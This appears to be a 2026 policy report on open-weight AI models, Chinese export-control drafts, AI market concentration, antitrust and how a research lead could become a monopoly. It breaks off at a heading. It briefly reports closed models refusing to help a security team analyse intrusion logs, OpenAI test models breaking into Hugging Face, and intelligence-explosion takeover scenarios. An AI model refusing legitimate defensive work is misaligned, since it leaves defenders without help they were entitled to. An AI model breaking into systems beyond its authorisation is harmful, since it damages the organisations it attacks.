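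Alibaba has changed its policy more than once. It offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8's top model and, like Moonshot, asked companies that host it for a share of their revenue. Webster thinks Alibaba probably kept the earlier model closed for business reasons. As a large cloud company, it can serve customers on its own computers and sell them other services. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a disagreement inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

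Charging hosts makes a model less open, but the fees may let its developer afford to keep publishing. Under a fully permissive licence, a host could sell access to Kimi K3 and pay Moonshot nothing. A hospital that runs the model for its own staff would lose little if only hosts and very large companies had to pay.

A developer can also restrict access to a model less visibly, by delaying the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights 11 days later. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison noted at the time. Between launch and the release of the weights, customers could use the model only through Moonshot. A developer could extend this period to several months and still say that it published all its models.

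### Beijing's second thoughts

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links this to growing concern about what the models can do in cyberattacks. China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss options that went as far as banning public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower idea, in which foreigners could still use the models online but would face limits on downloading the weights.

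Chinese scholars had already proposed something in between. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Basic models would need only to be registered. Frontier models would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bore directly on national security.

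Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai. Webster warns against reading this as a decision to keep models open, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance openness with security and control.

So far, Beijing has evidently considered the risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change that view, because the authorities already watch Chinese internet users closely. A cyberattack on China using a Chinese model might change it, as might proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Even then, officials could require safeguards instead of forbidding publication.

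An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the compute to use them on a threatening scale and the United States, which has the compute, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for armies but poor for criminals, who can rent a machine that runs Kimi K3 for less than $2,000 a day.

Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably run into new dangers first. Officials in Beijing may believe that this gives them time to block the next Chinese release, but they will have less time as Chinese models catch up. They therefore have more reason to intervene when Chinese developers do well, which is also when Chinese models would do most to prevent an American monopoly.

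Closing the models would be a misstep that reduced Chinese influence and gave American companies an opening, according to Jamison (2026) in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*.

### The October draft

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

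According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the restrictions would cover the core technology of any large language model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, had two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten best models. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Almost any Chinese model near the frontier would therefore meet at least one of these conditions.

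The effect would depend on what the developer did with the model.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, a website or an API | Exempt |
| Keeps offering weights that are already public | Exempt |
| Installs an unpublished frontier model on computers abroad | Restricted |
| Transfers ownership of a frontier model's technology to a foreign buyer | Restricted |
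| Exports the core technology of a model trained on "core" national data | Forbidden |
| Publishes a new frontier model's weights for the first time | Unclear, perhaps a simplified licence |

The last row matters most to the rest of the world. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This suggests that at least some open-source exports would need a licence. The most likely reading is that developers would need permission to publish a new frontier model but could then leave it online. Officials could approve every application at first and become stricter later without changing the rules.

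The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. But exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later and published its 2.8 trillion weights in early November, about when it had promised. So either registration didn't apply to publishing weights or it caused no noticeable delay.

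The draft controls seem to have been written largely to stop companies from moving technology abroad, rather than to stop them from publishing models. In 2025 the Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and 荣 argues that the case helped bring about the new controls. They would let officials stop such a transfer before it happened.

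*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary by Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The draft is milder than the options reported in July, but it could create a licensing system that Beijing might later use to stop a release.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, many governments would be affected. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they built their models, 23 relied at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Those projects could keep the versions they had but might have to look elsewhere for newer ones.

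### Who pays for free models

Most Chinese start-ups that publish their models depend on investors. Zhipu lost about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about 190 million yuan, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Investors were still enthusiastic in January 2026, when MiniMax raised $619 million in its Hong Kong listing and its share price doubled on the first day.

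It is hard to recover such losses by selling access to a published model, because the developer has to compete with every other host. A share of the hosts' revenue helps, but paying for a frontier model takes a great many customers. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million hours on a single H200, which would cost roughly $200 million at $3 an hour. If hosts passed on 10 percent of their revenue, a heavy user who consumed 50 million output tokens a month, at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million, would bring the developer $600 a year. To pay for one run, without counting experiments or salaries, the developer would need almost 350,000 such users for a year, and by then the model would be out of date.

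State subsidies help developers, though some are worth less than they sound. Luong reports that three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. If a chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, halving the bill saves 6 to 8 cents an hour on a chip that rents for several dollars an hour. The saving is greater with Huawei's chips, because it takes more of them to do the same work. Beijing also subsidises customers who buy access to models, which gives developers income.

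American companies can spend far more than Chinese ones. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies. Another estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion, less than a third of the American figure.

In mid-2026, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results in October therefore don't refute the forecast. If the funding trouble began in December, the forecast would put the effect on models between March and September 2027.

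A shortage of money wouldn't necessarily end publication. Alibaba can pay for its models out of its other businesses, and a start-up could publish smaller models while charging for its best one. Competition may still force some companies out. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, but describes a crowded open-weight market in which users concentrate on a few models.

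### Who else could publish

American companies are the most likely to replace Chinese developers as publishers of the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measurements of 3 December. If Chinese developers published nothing more and American open-weight models stayed as far behind the closed frontier as they were then, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model until an American model caught up in about 12 weeks, around 25 February 2027. By then, the lag between the best open-weight model and the closed frontier would have grown from three months to almost six, and it would stay there.

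This may be too optimistic, because most of the large open models that American companies released earlier in 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Those companies would also lose their starting point and have to train more models from scratch, which takes longer and costs far more.

On the other hand, American companies might publish more if Chinese competition disappeared, because businesses would still want models they could run themselves. Lambert points to Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and models from a smaller company, Arcee AI, and expects American open models to start regaining users in early 2027. Nvidia has a particular reason to publish, because anyone who runs a free model needs chips.

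Public institutions could publish models too. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. This is more open than anything from Moonshot or Amazon, and no company can withdraw it. But the Swiss model is much smaller and far less capable than Kimi K3. A public consortium that wanted to publish models near the frontier would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new one at least once a year.

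## Would restrictions leave AI in fewer hands?

Restricting open-weight models would probably leave AI in fewer hands. Three American companies already receive most of what American businesses spend on access to AI models, and open-weight models are the main alternative to them. Judging by figures from late 2025, a ban on Chinese models alone would hardly change the three companies' share of spending, but it would weaken their customers' bargaining position. Supporters of restrictions reply that some models are too dangerous to publish, which can be true even if the restrictions also enrich the companies that ask for them.

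### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft published its open letter against restricting open-weight models on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signers that afternoon. Krikorian (2026) gave the number as 35 in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, and Microsoft said it had passed 270 by 3 August.

The signers argue that if many organisations can adapt and run the same open-weight model, developers have to compete with one another, and so do the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. A customer that can download a model is also harder to lock in. The signers want the government to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. They accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem, but defend distillation as a normal technique. The letter doesn't mention China, although the models most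 at risk of restriction that week were Chinese.

Most of the signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more of them than a handful of closed providers. Kimi K3's running costs support this, since a company that serves only its own staff gets less work out of each chip than a large host does. Microsoft offers both closed and open models through its cloud. DigitalOcean sells access to Kimi K3, and DoorDash uses Chinese models without paying their developers. The nonprofit signers, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, have less to gain, though many of the corporate signers pay membership fees to the Linux Foundation.

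Axios reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not join. This suggests that a developer's position on restrictions doesn't depend only on whether its models are closed. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in Washington against Chinese open-weight models that same week. OpenAI could do both without contradicting itself, because it publishes some smaller open-weight models and would gain if Chinese ones disappeared.

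Two days before Microsoft's more famous letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science office and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Its letter was more precise about what the government should leave alone. The association accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure where a company in a hostile country controls a model or runs it remotely. But it saw no reason to apply those rules to published weights on American servers, unless the foreign company kept some control or could see the data.

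### Where the 88 percent comes from

The usual evidence that AI is already concentrated is an estimate that three companies have 88 percent of the American business market, with Anthropic at 40 percent, OpenAI at 27 percent and Google at 21 percent. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025 the firm asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies what share of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each application and compared the results with developers' published financial information. The figures cover only models that a company's software reaches through an API, so they leave out chatbot subscriptions.

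Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. It also describes the 88 percent inconsistently, as a share of usage in the text but as an approximate share of spending in a footnote. The firm's mid-year figures, which added up to 77 percent, reflected usage, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Part of the apparent rise within 2025 may therefore come from the change of measure.

A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of spending. The survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who also forecast the shares for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each investor found a company it had backed in the lead. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for logging calls to AI models, published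 shares based on its customers' logs.

| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 69% |
| Tully and colleagues, late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| a16z survey, forecast for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |
| Langfuse, October 2024 | 7% | 83% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7% | 55% | 13% | 76% |

The two investors disagree about which company leads but agree that the three have almost 90% of the market. Langfuse's data show the three companies' combined share falling, though its customers are mostly software developers, who may try unusual models more readily than a bank would.

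The combined share also doesn't show how evenly the three companies divide the market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, so that a complete monopoly scores 10,000. By Menlo's estimates, the three companies contributed 2,693 points in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Their total barely changed because OpenAI lost its dominance while the other two grew. Smaller suppliers would add more to the 2023 score, so the market may have become less concentrated by this measure. The score is still well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

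White House officials see healthy competition in the same market. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council said that America was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that they kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### What a ban would change

Chinese models accounted for 1 percent of the API use that Menlo measured, and all open-weight models for 11 percent. If Chinese models had been banned and all their users had switched to the big three, the big three's combined share would have risen only from 88 to 89 percent. Banning all open-weight models could have raised it to 99 percent. Even without a ban, the share of open-weight models had fallen to 11 percent from 19 percent a year earlier. Tully and colleagues attribute this partly to Meta's Llama models, which had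 been the most popular with large companies but had stopped improving.

These figures are a year old and probably understate the effect on smaller companies. The Little Tech Association cites a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Spending is also a poor measure of how much people use a free product. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites the organisation's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the money. If that is right, closed models earn about 12 times as much as open ones for the same amount of work.

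A ban could also hurt customers who never use an open model. A company that could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro can use that option to negotiate a better price from Anthropic or OpenAI, but not if the law forbids switching. Without Chinese models, American customers would wait about six months instead of three for an open-weight alternative to any new closed model.

A US ban on Chinese models would increase the power of a few companies inside the United States, but it wouldn't create a global monopoly, because companies in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could still use Chinese models. A global monopoly would become more likely only if restrictions stopped Chinese developers from making or publishing good models, or if many other countries adopted the same ban.

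Allowing open weights doesn't guarantee competition either. Krikorian argues that power is moving from the models to the software around them, which controls what a model may read, do and remember. If a closed developer's software holds years of a company's records in a form that no other program can read, the company may stay with that developer even when a free model is just as good. Krikorian compares such companies to farmers who own their tractors but depend on the manufacturer for the software, and advises developers to store such records in a portable format and keep a second model ready.

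### The case for restrictions

Krikorian finds it notable that the loudest safety warnings came when models had become cheap and competition was moving to the surrounding software, but says this doesn't prove a conspiracy. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Krikorian also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Anthropic had a commercial interest then too, but the Chinese models that now compete with it did not yet exist.

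Krikorian also argues that withdrawing a closed model affects only the developer's customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. At least some of them were, since the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 used ordinary Claude accounts. Anthropic could not have stopped them if they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines.

In July, British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills showed that the danger from open weights is more than hypothetical. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the tests that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack weakly defended networks unaided.

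But an incident that same month showed why defenders may want open models. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the closed models the team tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Developers of closed models could prevent such refusals by giving verified security teams a version that allows this work. Until they do, a rule that removed models like GLM-5.2 would leave such a team worse off, while a well-equipped attacker might find another model.

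### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model?

Commey built a mathematical model of this last possibility. In it, a developer has an AI that is useful to both attackers and defenders, and must decide whether to publish the weights. If the developer withholds them, other people look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the closed model, buy access through a middleman, or get a comparable model from another country.

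Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of finding one next month doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. The probability that a member of the group has a substitute after t years is:

P(t) = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey initially sets λ at 0.95 a year for well-equipped adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. The average wait is therefore about 13 months for the adversaries and 17 months for the defenders.

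| Time since the developer withheld the model | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

After a year, withholding still holds back 39 percent of adversaries but 50 percent of defenders. This result follows from the assumption that adversaries are better at finding substitutes. If defenders found substitutes faster, withholding would hold back a larger share of adversaries than of defenders.

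Even with Commey's rates, withholding the weights can still be the better policy. Amateurs have hardly any other way to get a capable model, so publication gives them an ability they would otherwise lack for years. If there are many of them and they do a lot of damage, that damage can outweigh the help to defenders. The harm can also last, because nobody can recall published weights.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's starting values make it worth 1.10 units to an adversary and 0.95 to a defender. Multiplying these values by the share of each group that still has no substitute after a year gives a gain from publication of 0.43 units for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so the defenders' advantage almost disappears. Defenders also gain only if they use the model to protect something. Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the model finds it, but a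 fix doesn't help anyone until people install it.

Commey combines all this into a single measure of social welfare and uses it to compare four policies. With the starting values, giving selected defenders early access and publishing the weights later scores best. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, followed by keeping the model closed and then publishing with hardly any safeguards. The best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

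A head start is useful only if the selected defenders finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders finish at a rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, the probability that a head start of τ years succeeds is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year, so protection takes about five months on average. The probability of success is then 42 percent with a head start of three months, 60 percent with six months and 70 percent with a year. By most estimates, open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so no single developer can count on a head start much longer than that, whatever it does with its own weights.

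Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 18 percent of them. That share was 2.5 percent in the quarter of cases with the least misuse by amateurs and 38 percent in the quarter with the most. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. With a narrower range of values, the overall share fell to 8 percent, and with a wider range it rose to 32 percent.

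### What the model leaves out

The rates are illustrative rather than measured. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find a substitute.

The model also assumes that each group searches independently. In practice, one new open-weight model can end the search for everybody on the same day. If one appears after six months, withholding delays most adversaries and most defenders by the same six months, apart from the defenders who can't afford the chips. Commey's difference between the two groups would largely disappear, along with most of the security benefit of withholding.

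More importantly, the model can't show whether restrictions would concentrate AI, because it contains no competing companies, prices or next generation of AI. Competition is just one part of a number for each policy's general benefits, which Commey sets at 0.34 a year for publication with safeguards and 0.08 for staying closed. The model's results depend heavily on how much one assumes the benefits of openness are worth. As that assumed value rises from the lowest to the highest quarter of its range, the share of cases in which staying closed comes out best falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent.

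Commey considers companies' motives separately and finds that they can lead a developer to restrict its model too much or publish it too readily. A developer that withholds its model keeps its subscription income and its users' data whether or not anyone is safer. One that publishes may win customers for its other products or undercut a rival, while other people suffer from any misuse. This applies as much to Nvidia and Microsoft as to Anthropic. A government that wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to publish should therefore test the model itself rather than rely on any of these companies.

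### Competition law

Governments can also act against concentration directly. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain competition, mergers that substantially reduce it, and unfair methods of gaining or keeping a monopoly. The government could use it to block OpenAI from buying Anthropic, or to stop a leading developer from signing exclusive contracts that keep chips from its competitors. But the law doesn't prohibit a company from getting far ahead by building a better model.

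Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. A lead in AI currently lasts months, so by the time a court ruled, a monopoly might already have disappeared or become impossible to undo.

The Trump administration has made American leadership in AI a priority, whereas its predecessor wanted to enforce competition law in AI early, according to WSGR's *2026 Antitrust Year in Preview* (2026). The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April that America should be "a giant in the AI space globally" but that companies must not collude (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, says it is watching the inputs to AI very carefully, according to the law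 firm Proskauer. But the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that it opened in September was about harm to consumers (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

The main antitrust dispute of 2026 was about whether the leading AI companies should be allowed to cooperate more. They asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow AI development together, which the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for such permission the week before (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).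 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of already coordinating a slowdown that harms paying subscribers.

Whether an exemption would concentrate AI depends on what the companies agreed to do with it. If they only paused their own training, smaller developers and Chinese ones would have time to catch up. If they also agreed on whom to supply, or on standards that only they could afford to meet, they would be protecting their position.

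A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to let developers cooperate on safety. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate about whether existing law is enough or the agencies should issue clearer guidance. Under either approach, officials could approve an agreement on safety tests without approving one on prices or release dates.

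### Public computers

A government could also try to add a competitor by paying for computers. The table shows estimates of how long three installations would take to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The estimates use the speed of an H200 at 40 percent efficiency, and newer chips would be faster.

| Installation | AI chips | Time for the run |
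|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI computer | About 5,400 | About 17 months |
| One planned European "gigafactory" | About 100,000 | About 1 month |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre | About 550,000 | About 5 days |

Britain has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. This will help universities and start-ups, and a group of British companies is already using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model. But by the time Isambard-AI finished a training run on the scale of a recent Claude model, the model would be far out of date.

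The European Union plans four or five gigafactories, and one of them would have enough chips for a frontier training run. Of the public projects Woodward and Rogoyski describe, these come closest to the frontier. They would still have to buy their chips from American companies and pay about twice as much for electricity as American data centres do. The consortia running them would also need researchers who know how to train a frontier model, and chips for the experiments that come before the training run. Woodward and Rogoyski believe that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models.

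Large budgets can even make a country more dependent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and it has its own open-weight models, called Falcon. In return for an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt data centre campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

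### Guaranteed access for allies

A country without frontier models can try to secure access to another country's. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies. Under these agreements, the United States would publish its criteria for cutting off a model, consult allies before doing so, exempt their essential users and provide a remedy if it broke the agreement. The June 2026 order had none of these protections and cut off allied users overnight.

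Such guarantees would spread the use of frontier models without spreading control of them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because it could never fully rely on American assurances. Building a rival to the frontier AI developers would be harder, because a navigation system stays useful for decades while an AI model soon needs replacing.

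The US government also guards against this risk to its own agencies. Commey notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum requires them to prevent suppliers from unilaterally disabling or changing the AI in their national security systems.

### A layered strategy for everyone else

Because no guarantee is completely reliable, Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without a frontier developer combine several kinds of protection. The costs in the table are theirs, and the one given for a shared cluster is their figure for 100,000 chips.

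| Protection | Rough cost | Effect at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements on access | Mainly diplomatic | More countries can use frontier models |
| Domestic computers running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | None, but a fallback some months behind |
| National models adapted from open-weight ones | Less than $10 million each | None |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Some outside checks on frontier models |
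| Computers shared between countries | $3 billion to $5 billion for a large cluster | Possibly a new developer |
| Basic computer security | Varies | None, but protection from many attacks |

The domestic fallback looks affordable. Renting the chips to run a hundred copies of Kimi K3 would cost about $33 million a year. That many copies is enough for the most important government offices and infrastructure operators, though not for a whole economy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such operators to have two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and one open-weight model. Operators should keep the weights on their own machines and regularly practise switching to that model, because a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can cut off Claude.

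Testing is cheap compared with training, and it addresses a part of the monopoly problem that funding for computers doesn't. A monopolist is more dangerous if nobody else can check what its models can do. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute tests the best American models and publishes some of the results. It can test closed models only while their developers cooperate.

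The domestic fallback works only if someone keeps publishing good open-weight models and countries remain free to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries could lose this freedom if the United States begins deciding which foreign open-weight models its allies may use. If an ally agreed to give up Chinese models, Washington could then control both its main supplier and its fallback.

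## Could a lead of a few months become a lasting monopoly?

A lead of a few months could become a lasting monopoly if AI makes AI research much faster and the leader keeps its best research tools to itself. Everyone else might then only ever get older models. Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. But its competitors have not fallen further behind on public tests, and no company had pulled away from all the others by December 2026.

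### How a lead could grow

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. A developer can use a new model for this work as soon as training ends, weeks or months before selling it. The new model helps the developer build a successor sooner, and the successor helps even more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it produces years of progress in months. Rivals do the same work with weaker models, so they gain less.

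Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a rival and then trains a model that lets it do research five times as fast. The rival needs four months to build an equally useful model, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would in 20 months at today's pace. From then on, both work five times as fast. The rival is still four months behind, but that gap now amounts to 20 months of progress at today's pace.

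If the rival never gets such a model, perhaps because it lacks chips, it falls further behind every month. If the leader works *s* times as fast as today, the gap after *T* months is 4 + (*s* − 1)*T* months of progress at today's pace.

| Leader's research speed | Gap if the rival speeds up four months later | Gap after a year if the rival never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 8 months | 16 months |
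| 5 times | 20 months | 52 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 112 months |

A rival that speeds up later than the leader still reaches each level of ability four months after it. Whether the leader has a monopoly then depends on what it can do with a much better model during those four months. A rival that never speeds up falls too far behind to compete.

### Bostrom's decisive advantage

The best-known version of this fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the first developer gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert. If this takes days, hardly any rivals will be close enough to catch up in time, but if it takes decades, many will. If it takes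 months or a few years, either could happen.

Bostrom compared AI development with earlier technology races, in which the second country usually followed within months or a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. A four-month lead in AI would therefore be decisive only if the most important step were very quick. A country can also be the only one with a powerful weapon and not take over the world, as the United States was for four years with the atomic bomb.

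Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks a lead could become a lasting monopoly that quickly. In the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a post that criticises such scenarios for ignoring open-weight models, Kokotajlo wrote that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion would be "so long that it means irrelevance". The post's author objected that if a model could help someone design a deadly organism in 2028, an open-weight equivalent could do the same in 2029. Kokotajlo replied that the leader's superintelligent systems would by then probably catch the terrorists or limit the damage, but was not confident of this.

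Both could be right, because an older model can do a lot of harm without necessarily being good enough to restrain someone who has a far better one. In that case, the spread of AI would give many people dangerous tools without giving anyone a way to check the leader.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)).

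METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did during that period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

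METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI therefore supplies about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without it Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, a four-month lead equals progress that used to take a little under eight months. That is a bigger lead than before, but much smaller than the 20 months in the example.

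The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

On public tests, open-weight models lagged the leading American models by about four months in spring 2026 and three in December. If only the American companies had sped up, the lag would have grown, so Chinese developers must have sped up about as much, whether through their own AI tools, distillation or more chips. On private tests, however, the lag grew in the first half of the year, which fits the runaway-lead argument better.

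In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic has methods that its competitors lack. Keeping them secret protects its lead, but also makes it harder for the public to find out how large that lead is.

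METR's researchers did see the unredacted material. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

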